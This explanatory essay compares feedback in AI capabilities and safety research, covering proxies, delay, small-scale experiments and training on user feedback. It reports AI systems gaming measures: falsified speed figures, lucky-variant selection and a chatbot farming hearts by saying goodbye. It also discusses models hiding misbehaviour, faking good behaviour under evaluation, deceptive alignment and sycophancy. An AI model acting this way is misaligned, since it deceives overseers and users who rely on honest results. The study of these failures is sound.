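# Does AI Capabilities Research Also Depend on Slow Deployment Feedback?

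## What is the claimed difference between safety and capability feedback?

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost, such as by finding a better way to train a language model or a cheaper way to run one. Safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm or acting against what their developers and users intend. Alignment research, a large branch of safety research, deals with the system's own goals and behavior, including what it does when no one is monitoring it.

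Many people in AI believe that safety research gets worse feedback than capabilities research. They argue that lab tests can reveal a model's capabilities within hours or days, while some safety failures appear only after large numbers of people have started using the model. In both fields, researchers use the results of one change to decide what to change next, so progress depends a good deal on how quickly they get results and how far they can trust them. The question has become more pressing as companies hand more of their research to AI systems. If these systems can check capabilities results easily but safety results only with difficulty, automation will speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

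### Where evidence about a model comes from

Deployment feedback is evidence about a model that comes from people using it for their own purposes after release, such as a programmer's cancelled subscription, complaints about wrong dosages, or a transcript published in a newspaper. Offline evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of tasks or in simulated environments, with no real users. Examples include a thousand maths problems with known answers, or a simulated company inbox for the model to manage. People often help test models before release too, but a contractor who spends a week trying to get bomb recipes out of an unreleased model is following a brief, whereas users do things that nobody at the company would have thought to include in one.

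Expert review is another source of feedback. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says that before launching a model it runs evaluations on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Its own experts also spend a lot of time with the model to catch what the evaluations miss, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Neither the evaluations nor the expert review requires a release. The newsletter Interconnects says the whole process uses hundreds of signals, including A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get one of two versions and OpenAI looks at engagement time and clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. A/B tests count as deployment feedback even though they come before the full launch, because the users are using the model for their own purposes. Company staff who use an unreleased model in their daily work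 are harder to classify, because they also use it for real purposes but are few, skilled and fairly similar to one another.

Nearly everything a lab can measure before release is a proxy, a measure that stands in for the outcome the lab cares about. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people or models optimise for the measure.

Part of the effect is statistical. A model's score is the sum of its true quality, V, and the test's error, E. A lab that tries a hundred variants and keeps the top scorer selects for both high quality and lucky error. If V and E are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, a variant that scores ten points above average is, in expectation, only five points better than average, even though nobody has cheated. The problem gets worse when someone or something inflates E directly. *AI Safety Seems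 Hard to Measure*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gives the example of an AI system that is assigned to make a website run faster and falsifies the figures on loading time. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training signal or test without doing what it was meant to reward.

### The five parts of a feedback delay

Feedback delay is the time between a change to a model and reliable knowledge of its effect. When the effect is a fault, reliable knowledge often comes only after someone has fixed it and confirmed that it hasn't returned. The delay therefore has five parts, which ordinary software illustrates well.

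Suppose a company updates its calendar app on 15 January, and the new version mishandles recurring meetings when the clocks change. The error first occurs ten weeks later, on the last Sunday in March. On Monday people turn up an hour late, but most blame themselves or whoever sent the invitation, so the company doesn't receive a complaint that mentions the app until Thursday. Engineers then take two days to trace the cause, because the fault affects only meetings set up in another time zone. They fix it in an afternoon, but they can't confirm that the fix works until the clocks change again in October, unless they set a test clock forward.

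That trick with the test clock would also have worked in January, and it would have taken a minute. Offline evaluation takes little time or effort when someone has already thought of the fault.

Feedback on AI models can be delayed at any of the five steps. A sycophantic model, one that flatters or agrees with users at the expense of truth or their interests, may do harm within an hour of release, but users who enjoy the flattery have no reason to complain, so the harm takes longer to notice. Tracing the harm to its cause can also be slow, because a new version of a model usually differs from the old one in many ways.

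### What people who hold the claim say

The version about time is the most familiar and has the weakest support. A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional, a newsletter about AI policy, argues that dissatisfied customers push a company to fix weak capabilities, while lawsuits and public outcry push it to fix safety problems more slowly and less directly. The commenter contrasts the decades that societies took to deal with tobacco and leaded petrol with the phone industry's quick move to smartphones. The comment offers no data on AI, and the tobacco example involves more than one of the five parts. Lung cancer does take decades to appear in a smoker, but much of the wait came after the evidence was in, when commercial and political obstacles delayed the fix, so faster detection would not have shortened it much.

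Researchers who write about the asymmetry mostly make a different complaint, that safety is hard to measure at all. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that this may make safety harder to accelerate than capabilities, and point to AI systems' attempts to hide misbehaviour. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that capability gains are easier to score and verify, and that they suit training on verifiable rewards, which are signals a program can check, such as a passed unit test or a correct answer. The qualities people want from a safe system, such as not deceiving anyone and not seeking power, are hard even to define. Lermen adds that a model cannot fake high performance but can fake good behaviour if it recognises that it may be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. The claim about performance is too strong,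 because a model can fake high performance by reward hacking wherever the test has a loophole.

Karnofsky wishes AI safety research consisted of running a test, trying another method if the result is bad, and feeling fairly reassured if it is good. He thinks car safety research mostly works this way, and capabilities research does too. Even failures in car safety are bearable, since a handful of accidents leads to a recall, a design change and more testing. But if an AI system can reason about its situation, a good result may mean that developers have trained it to be less deceptive, to deceive better, or to deceive only when it is unlikely to be caught.

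Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes two differences in what researchers have to show. Capabilities researchers demonstrate that an ability is present, while safety researchers have to give evidence that a hazard is absent. Capabilities researchers also care about average performance, while safety researchers care about the worst case.

Because of the second difference, safety testing can require far more data than capability testing. Suppose a model can answer 70% of the questions in some subject. A test of 1,000 questions will measure that rate to within about three percentage points 95% of the time. Suppose the same model also gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1% chance of including even one such case. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one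 in 100,000, testers would need roughly 300,000 conversations in a row without a failure. A service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about ten failures daily. Testers can find failures in fewer conversations by focusing on situations where failures are likely, if they can guess which situations those are.

The best argument that some safety failures appear only in deployment is that they are rare, but a rare bug in a model's arithmetic would be just as hard to find before deployment. Safety researchers face this problem more often because they more often care about rare events.

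A further argument is that direct feedback on safety can be too dangerous to collect. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that Charlie Griffin wrote for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to a patient shows its effects directly but may kill the patient. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not match what happens in a body. Griffin's capabilities example is an AI system that learns to make money. Its developers could score it on a virtual trading wallet, then on a real one, then on the value of a whole company. The risk rises smoothly with each step, and even at the last one a reckless firm might collect several rounds of feedback. Nobody can do the equivalent for the alignment of a system far more capable than people, because the direct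 test would mean deploying a misaligned system and letting it cause a catastrophe.

Griffin also remarks in a footnote that sparse rewards seem to affect the two fields more evenly. Sparse rewards are close to what people mean by slow feedback. So Griffin, who gives one of the clearer statements of the asymmetry, attributes it much more to how safe the tests are than to how long feedback takes.

Several of these arguments compare a capabilities researcher's benchmark, a standard test on which many models get a score, with a safety researcher's real goal, which is how models behave in the world. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), for example, contrasts the tight loop of training and benchmarking with the missing signal of whether a deployed model misbehaves. But a benchmark is also only a proxy. According to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to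 closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. A capabilities team learns quickly whether a score went up, but that doesn't establish whether the model became more useful. Safety teams have quick scores too, such as how often a model lies in a fixed set of scenarios. A fair comparison would match scores with scores and real-world outcomes with real-world outcomes. Some asymmetry would probably remain, because a misleading safety score can do far more harm than a misleading coding score, but it would be smaller than is usually claimed.

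### Carlsmith's division of research

Measurable and unmeasurable work do not divide neatly between safety and capabilities research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it.

He calls one kind of work "number-go-up", where the evaluator checks whether a clear quantitative metric has improved. His central example is cross-entropy loss on internet text, which measures how badly a model predicts what comes next (lower is better). In what he calls normal science, the evaluator asks fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what testable predictions it makes. He includes physics, biology, and also mathematics, because people are good at checking proofs. In conceptual research, the evaluator has no experiments or proofs to rely on and can only think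 about the work and argue. His main examples are philosophy and futurism, and he thinks humanity has a poor record of settling questions that way.

Whether work counts as normal science depends on how it can be checked, so even a great leap of thought can qualify. Einstein's relativity counts because it made predictions that others could test. Work can also change category. Deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training to serve some other end, began as theory, but researchers now run experiments on parts of it.

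Capabilities research involves a lot of "number-go-up" work, which aims to improve a measurable score, and a good deal of normal science, which involves choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Safety research involves both. One team can lower a model's rate of sycophancy or reward hacking much as another raises a coding score, and a large body of safety work consists of ordinary experiments on models. Safety research also includes a third kind of work that relies on conceptual judgement: definitions, accounts of how things might go wrong, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith worries most about this third kind.

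Carlsmith is rather optimistic about the experimental part of safety research. Researchers can alter a model's insides at will and repeat a test at computer speed, which no biologist can do with a brain, and their experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments do. Delay is therefore not much of a handicap for this part of safety research. Carlsmith does see a difference in stakes. A team can try again if reward hacking makes a capabilities training run fail, but it may not get another try if reward hacking puts a critical flaw into a safety case for a dangerous system.

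### A forecast that puts numbers on the difference

A forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, turns such judgements into scores. The forecaster asks in what order AI will speed up ten areas of research tenfold. Five count as safety:

- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model
- alignment theory
- scalable oversight, or ways of supervising systems whose work is hard for people to judge
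- AI control, which looks for safeguards that hold even if the model is hostile
- evaluations of dangerous capabilities

The capabilities areas are pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, agent scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act), and the efficiency of training and running models.

Each area gets a score from 1 to 10 on seven weighted factors, with higher scores for areas that are easier to automate. The scores are judgements. The forecaster skimmed papers, settled on a score, and asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for theirs. The final score is a weighted average, in which the human score has a weight of five and the models' scores have a combined weight of three. The work took about a week, and the forecaster asks readers to take the conclusions lightly.

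Safety research scores 5.21 overall and capabilities research scores 6.45. The table breaks down that gap by factor. The last column is the difference between the two averages for each factor, multiplied by the factor's weight and divided by the sum of the weights.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
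| Routine work rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Company incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Labour rather than compute as the bottleneck | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Overall | 8.6 | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Feedback quality has a weight of 2.5 out of a total of 8.6. Capabilities areas score 4.07 points higher on it than safety areas, so equal feedback scores would remove about 1.18 points (4.07 × 2.5 / 8.6) of the 1.24-point gap between the two fields.

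Feedback appears to explain the whole gap partly because the other factors nearly cancel out. Safety research depends less on computing power and more on labour, which AI supplies, and this reduces the gap by 1.05. The five factors other than feedback and compute increase it by 1.11. If the compute factor is set equal for both fields, the gap grows to about 2.29, and feedback explains roughly half of it. The averages also hide some overlap between the fields. Pre-training algorithms, a capabilities area, score 5.37, which is lower than interpretability, AI control and dangerous-capability evaluations.

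The forecaster defines feedback quality as whether an area has clear and easily available criteria for success and failure. This measures clarity rather than speed, so an area could score well even if its researchers wait years for results. Task length is the factor closest to speed, and the two fields score almost the same on it, but it measures how long a piece of work takes and leaves out the wait for the outcome. Long tasks may eventually slow the measurement of capability too.

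The clarity of feedback and its delay are separate issues, though people often conflate them. Carlsmith notes that whether a business strategy made money is a clear question, but the answer can take a long time. In conceptual research, a colleague can read an argument about future AI systems, judge it sound within hours and be wrong. Carlsmith counts not having to wait for experiments as a reason such research might be easier to automate. The two problems also need different remedies, since adding a million users will shorten the wait for a rare failure but won't help determine whether the colleague was right.

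## Which capability research can proceed without users?

Much of capabilities research needs no users because its results can be scored clearly and quickly. An extreme example is autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent runs the experiments on its own. As the newsletter writer adlrocha explains in *Auto-research*, a person writes a page of instructions on what to explore and then leaves. The agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures how well it predicts unseen text. It keeps the edit if the result is better, and otherwise undoes it and tries something else. The agent runs twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

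In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect ran a similar loop on a larger scale. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, spent two weeks looking for ways to train a small model to a target in fewer steps. They made about 10,000 runs, or one every two minutes, and got the count down to 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

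Research that can proceed without users best supports the claim that capabilities research gets fast feedback. It relies on measurements of how well a model predicts text, whether its answers pass an automated check, and how much time or money it takes to reach a fixed level of performance.

### Prediction loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Cross-entropy loss, Carlsmith's main example of "number-go-up" research, measures how badly it does this. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

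L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same measurement on another scale, as e to the power L. Suppose a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is then 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, which means that the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

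The text used to train and test a language model already contains the right answers, so nobody has to grade the model. A researcher changes something, such as the arrangement of the layers or the optimiser (the rule for updating the model's weights), trains the model, and computes the loss on text held back from training. The researcher therefore waits about as long as the training takes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) train models with four million parameters in under an hour on a single GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training. The largest models train for weeks or months, but researchers can track the loss during the run and stop early if it looks wrong.

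### Verifiable rewards

A low loss doesn't mean that a model can finish a job, so developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the more successful behavior more likely. When a program can check success, no human has to judge the attempts to assign rewards. In mathematics, the program can compare the model's final answer with the known one or check a formal proof line by line. In programming, it can run the model's code against a set of tests.

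Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of training at a company that makes a coding tool. The model attempts each problem several times, and training shifts its weights toward the better attempts. If three of eight attempts pass, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.375. Each pass is then 0.625 above average, and each failure is 0.375 below. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem. This is one reason to change the difficulty during training, and Cursor moves toward harder problems over time.

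Checking an attempt usually takes seconds or minutes, though a long attempt can involve hundreds of actions before there is anything to check. A researcher who has changed the training method has to wait longer, because they need the success rate on new problems after a full training run. Cursor found that both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose during training.

Programs can't check everything a coding company wants. Cursor rewards its model for concise code, good engineering practice and clear communication. At one point the model started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or doing everything through the terminal, and Cursor adds rewards to discourage habits like these when it notices them. It can do all this before release, but it chose its training tasks to match how people most often use its product. A developer may also still reject code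 that passes tests.

### Cost and speed at fixed performance

Efficiency researchers set a performance target for a model and try to reach it with fewer resources. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight H100 GPUs. They can change almost anything in the training code, and the result is a time in seconds.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Shallow and moderate improvements, such as adopting a newly released software library, accounted for most of the speedup. But the contest also produced Muon, an optimiser that the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. The savings are greater over a longer period. According to Karpathy's figures, quoted in Willison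 (2026), training a model of GPT-2's ability cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026.

A single speedrun attempt now takes under two minutes, but a reliable result takes longer because performance varies between runs of the same code. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) recounts how three Yale students cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, in May 2026 after dozens of failed experiments. If times varied with a standard deviation of one second, detecting a gain of that size at two standard errors would take about 22 runs of each version, which would still take only an hour.

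Agents that skip this checking can mistake luck for progress. In July, METR (2026) set several agents to work on the speedrun and then re-ran their final programs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have made progress, but their gains disappeared in the re-runs. Both agents had tried many variants and kept the lucky ones, which is the statistical form of Goodhart's law. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though small ones compared with what people had already achieved.

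Faults can also go unnoticed even when scoring is fast. The speedrun's compiled code silently ignored one of its settings, and human entrants missed this for months, even though any of them could have re-run the program in minutes. An AI agent called Station eventually found it.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these fast loops involve small models, while the companies that pay for the research want to improve large ones. METR notes that it may take millions of dollars of computing to see how a new pretraining method affects a frontier model. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Trying ideas on small models and extrapolating is cheaper, but Lourie and colleagues say that this has not yet worked well enough to keep costs down, and that experiments now cost more in total than the final training run.

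The extrapolation relies on scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. A common one is

L(p, d) = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

where p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers fit the other constants to small runs and then calculate the loss for a large one.

Earlier work had found these laws unreliable for models under about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues found that they hold for models as small as four million parameters if researchers tune the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) far more thoroughly than usual. With four combinations of settings at each model size, no law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need more thorough tuning because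 fewer combinations work well for them. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best result at four million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

Lourie and colleagues then studied where to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. The field took almost three years to settle on putting them before each block of the network, now the standard design. They reached the same answer with 1,535 small runs, which by their figures used about as much computing as five runs of a billion-parameter model. However, their answer depended partly on assuming that both designs had the same E. The standard design stayed ahead under that assumption, but if each design had its own E, the other eventually overtook it at sizes larger than any they had tested. Estimates of E from small models vary widely, so the fitted curves alone couldn't settle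 which design was better. They also relied on the fact that the standard design was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they tested.

Loss then has to predict ability, and there is some good evidence that it does. Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then trained each version with identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. Three versions of one model are a small sample, but they connect loss, the signal that is easiest to obtain, with reward, which is closer to useful work. Lourie and colleagues also rely on earlier findings that models with the same loss have much the same abilities if they were trained on the same data.

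That condition rules out much research. A lab that adds more computer code to its training data may get a model that programs better but has a higher loss on ordinary web text. Lourie and colleagues offer their method only for changes to the model itself. This is a serious gap, because better data may be one of the main sources of progress.

Predicting scores on particular tasks is even harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup could alter the trend completely.

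Small experiments may also miss some of the best ideas. The essay *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* reports that algorithms discovered between 2012 and 2023 improved efficiency more as models grew. Such an idea could show no benefit in a five-minute test. A lab can quickly test a change on a small model, but it may have to wait for an expensive run to learn whether the change helps a large one.

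### An AI system that chooses the experiments

Fast experiments are of limited use if they are badly chosen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments in eight open-ended research tasks. The tasks included selecting training data, pretraining language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Resisting adversarial prompts is a safety problem, so at least some safety research can also use fast experiments.

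The model under test described each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 and reported the results. The model then decided what to try next. Each run ended after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, to work under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

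Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 GPU-hours to match a score that took the best expert 40. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its result comes from the other seven. Its runs cost $282 on average and the experts' cost $9,123, mostly because expert labor is expensive. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

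A central part of capabilities research is the cycle of choosing an experiment, reading the result and choosing the next. AI systems can now beat experts at this without any users. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked tasks that were easy to check. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the scores had little noise.

On four of the tasks, the study also hid the scoring method and validation data from two older Claude models. Their efficiency fell by half or slightly more, though with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the real scores poorly. Human researchers at the frontier also have to build their own measures, but the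 study did not test the experts under the same conditions.

The models also handled noise poorly. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

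TasteVal also supplies the research problem, which someone in a real lab has to choose. *rTaste* (2026) comes a little closer to testing that choice by giving agents a recent paper and asking them to propose five inexpensive experiments and predict the results. The agents were weaker at judging their own proposals, and organising them into a team didn't measurably improve the proposals.

### When the tests take weeks

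TasteVal is a slow test. Each experiment gets a score within minutes, but measuring how good a model is at research takes 40 to 120 hours per run. With 20 models and six runs per task, the study needed about 950 runs. Running them one after another at 120 hours each would have taken about 13 years.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's safety team, described the general problem in a comment on the automation forecast. The obvious way to test a model is to give it difficult tasks and see how it does. Once a model succeeds at most week-long tasks, the difficult ones take more than a week, so the test takes a very long time to produce useful results. Developers then have to work hard to speed up the test or find a quicker proxy.

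Suppose a test has 100 tasks and each machine can run one at a time. The table compares tasks that take the model an hour with tasks that take it a week.

| | One-hour tasks | One-week tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 100 hours | 100 weeks |
| 10 machines | 10 hours | 10 weeks |
| 100 machines | 1 hour | 1 week |
| 1,000 machines | 1 hour | 1 week |
| 20 rounds of testing on 100 machines | 20 hours | 20 weeks |

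Running tasks in parallel cuts the wait from nearly two years to a week, but it doesn't reduce the total machine time, and adding more machines can't shorten the wait further. Extra machines can test more versions of the model in the same week, but a researcher who needs each result to decide what to build next must still wait a week per decision, so 20 such decisions take almost five months.

Researchers usually call a task week-long if it takes a human expert a week, so a faster model could finish it sooner. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the best-known measure of task length in the same way, by human working time. A model that works ten times as fast as the expert would finish a 40-hour job in four hours, but it would save much less time on a job that consists largely of waiting for something else, such as a training run.

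Stopping a long test early, the natural shortcut, can give misleading results. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks models by how few training steps their agents need, after runs that often last several days. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro led Kimi K3, with 3,100 steps to 3,125. By the end, Kimi K3 led, with 2,930 steps to Sol Pro's 3,058.

Another proxy is to test the model on short pieces of a long job. If a job has 40 one-hour steps, and one failed step ruins it, a model that succeeds at 98% of steps will finish the job 45% of the time. At 99%, it will finish 67% of the time. It would take more than 2,000 single-step tests of each model to tell them apart. Agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, but a one-hour test won't show how well they do that late in a 40-hour job.

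Long tests are also hard to build because someone has to write each task and usually pay an expert to complete it. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's task set had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. With 14 tasks, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points.

Shah exempts two areas from the objection. Pretraining researchers already have a good proxy in perplexity, and researchers who make training or running a model more efficient don't need to measure its abilities again if those stay the same. But perplexity is less reliable when the training data changes, and some efficiency gains alter the model. Doing the same arithmetic faster is safe, while storing the model's weights less precisely might cause errors that show up only in long jobs. Neither exemption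 covers post-training, agent scaffolding or data generation.

The most direct test of safety, giving a system enough power to take over, would take even longer, but Griffin ruled out such tests as too dangerous. Safety researchers therefore already use proxies, many of which are short, as Shah points out. Shah eventually decided that the objection belonged under feedback quality rather than task length. The forecast gave capabilities research its largest advantage in feedback quality, and if Shah is right, that advantage will shrink as models take on longer work.

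## What do developers learn from users, and how quickly?

Developers learn largely from users about faults that lab tests can miss. A model may misread a vague request, take too long, or write working code that a programmer would rather not maintain. Some companies can now produce a new version of a model from users' reactions within hours.

### Ratings, choices and traces of use

The clearest signal is an explicit rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, but few people leave one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of messages.

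Developers can also show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Some records of these choices, called preference data, come from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between anonymous answers. Many others come from paid annotators, who can work before release, so collecting preference data doesn't always require deployment. However, Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's written guidelines may not share its users' priorities.

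Implicit signals require no extra work from the user. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two that Cursor uses. One is the "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code still in the user's project after a fixed time. The other comes from a language model that reads the user's next message to judge whether the code worked. A request for the next feature suggests that it did, while a pasted stack trace (the error report from a crashed program) suggests that it didn't.

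Users send chatbots plenty of follow-up messages, but many don't indicate whether the previous answer was good. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 of these messages from a collection of real chatbot conversations and used a language model to classify them as negative, neutral or positive. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Some of the negative ones were unfair, such as complaints about a correct refusal.

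A good complaint can show which part of an answer went wrong. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a whole sentence, and repeats that they wanted only yes or no. The training method then computes how likely the same model would have been to write each token of its answer if it had seen the complaint first. The signal for each token is

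ln(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 before it sees the complaint and 0.03 afterward. The signal for the comma is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training makes the comma less likely. The complaint barely changes the probability of "YES" itself, so the signal for that word is near zero.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' feedback improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones, which are closer to the work companies now want models to do.

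### Fitting a reward model

A training run can involve far more answers than people could ever judge. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts people's judgements, and use its scores instead. For side-by-side choices they often use the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

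P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that people choose A. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, in which case training narrows or reverses the gap between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters, so the scores rank answers but don't measure whether any of them is good.

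A heart rates a single message instead of comparing two, so Han and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the probability that a message would get one. They used a million examples, chosen so that 10% had hearts. Users naturally give hearts to only 0.1% of messages, so it takes about 100 million messages to collect those 100,000 hearts, and few companies could copy the method. Raising the share of hearts to 10% also makes the predicted probabilities much too high, although they can still be used to rank answers.

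Meta cares more about whether people return to the chatbot than about hearts. It defined a retained user as one who was active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. Users who gave hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of returning. Hearts are therefore a quick proxy for an outcome that takes up to two weeks to measure. The correlation doesn't prove that earning more hearts would make more people return, since someone who already likes the chatbot may leave hearts and come back.

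A reward model can also serve as an offline evaluation. Han and colleagues used one to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with the changes in how often users gave hearts when they got those versions. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. Meta needed users to build this test, but it can now reject a bad version before any user sees it. The ten versions had not been trained to earn hearts, though, so the result couldn't show whether the score would remain reliable for a model that had been.

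### An A/B test with a million prompts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. A round of training took one to two days on 256 H100 GPUs. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
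|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

If hearts arrive independently, the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum. For 1,000 and 1,097 hearts that is about 46, so the difference of 97 is 2.1 standard errors, just enough to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from under 1% to almost 19%. It should probably be wider, because the test randomised users and one user can send many prompts. With 100,000 prompts per version, the expected difference would be about 10 hearts and the standard error about 14, so the test would usually miss a real gain of this size.

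The most heavily optimised version received the most hearts, but it also had the most obvious fault. When a user typed gibberish, it sometimes replied with one farewell after another. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. The researchers found this by reading the responses, as it could not be seen in the rate of hearts.

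The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Training on what users like in the moment can also make a model sycophantic, as OpenAI discovered with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user will accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

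0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, though the real reward was more complicated. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed fewer.

This kind of training needs "on-policy" data, meaning data generated by the current version of the model. Once Cursor updates the weights, its existing records show the behavior of an older version, so it has to release the new version to collect more on-policy data. In September 2025, each round of training, including deployment, took between 1.5 and 2 hours.

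In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to change the model's weights and updates them.
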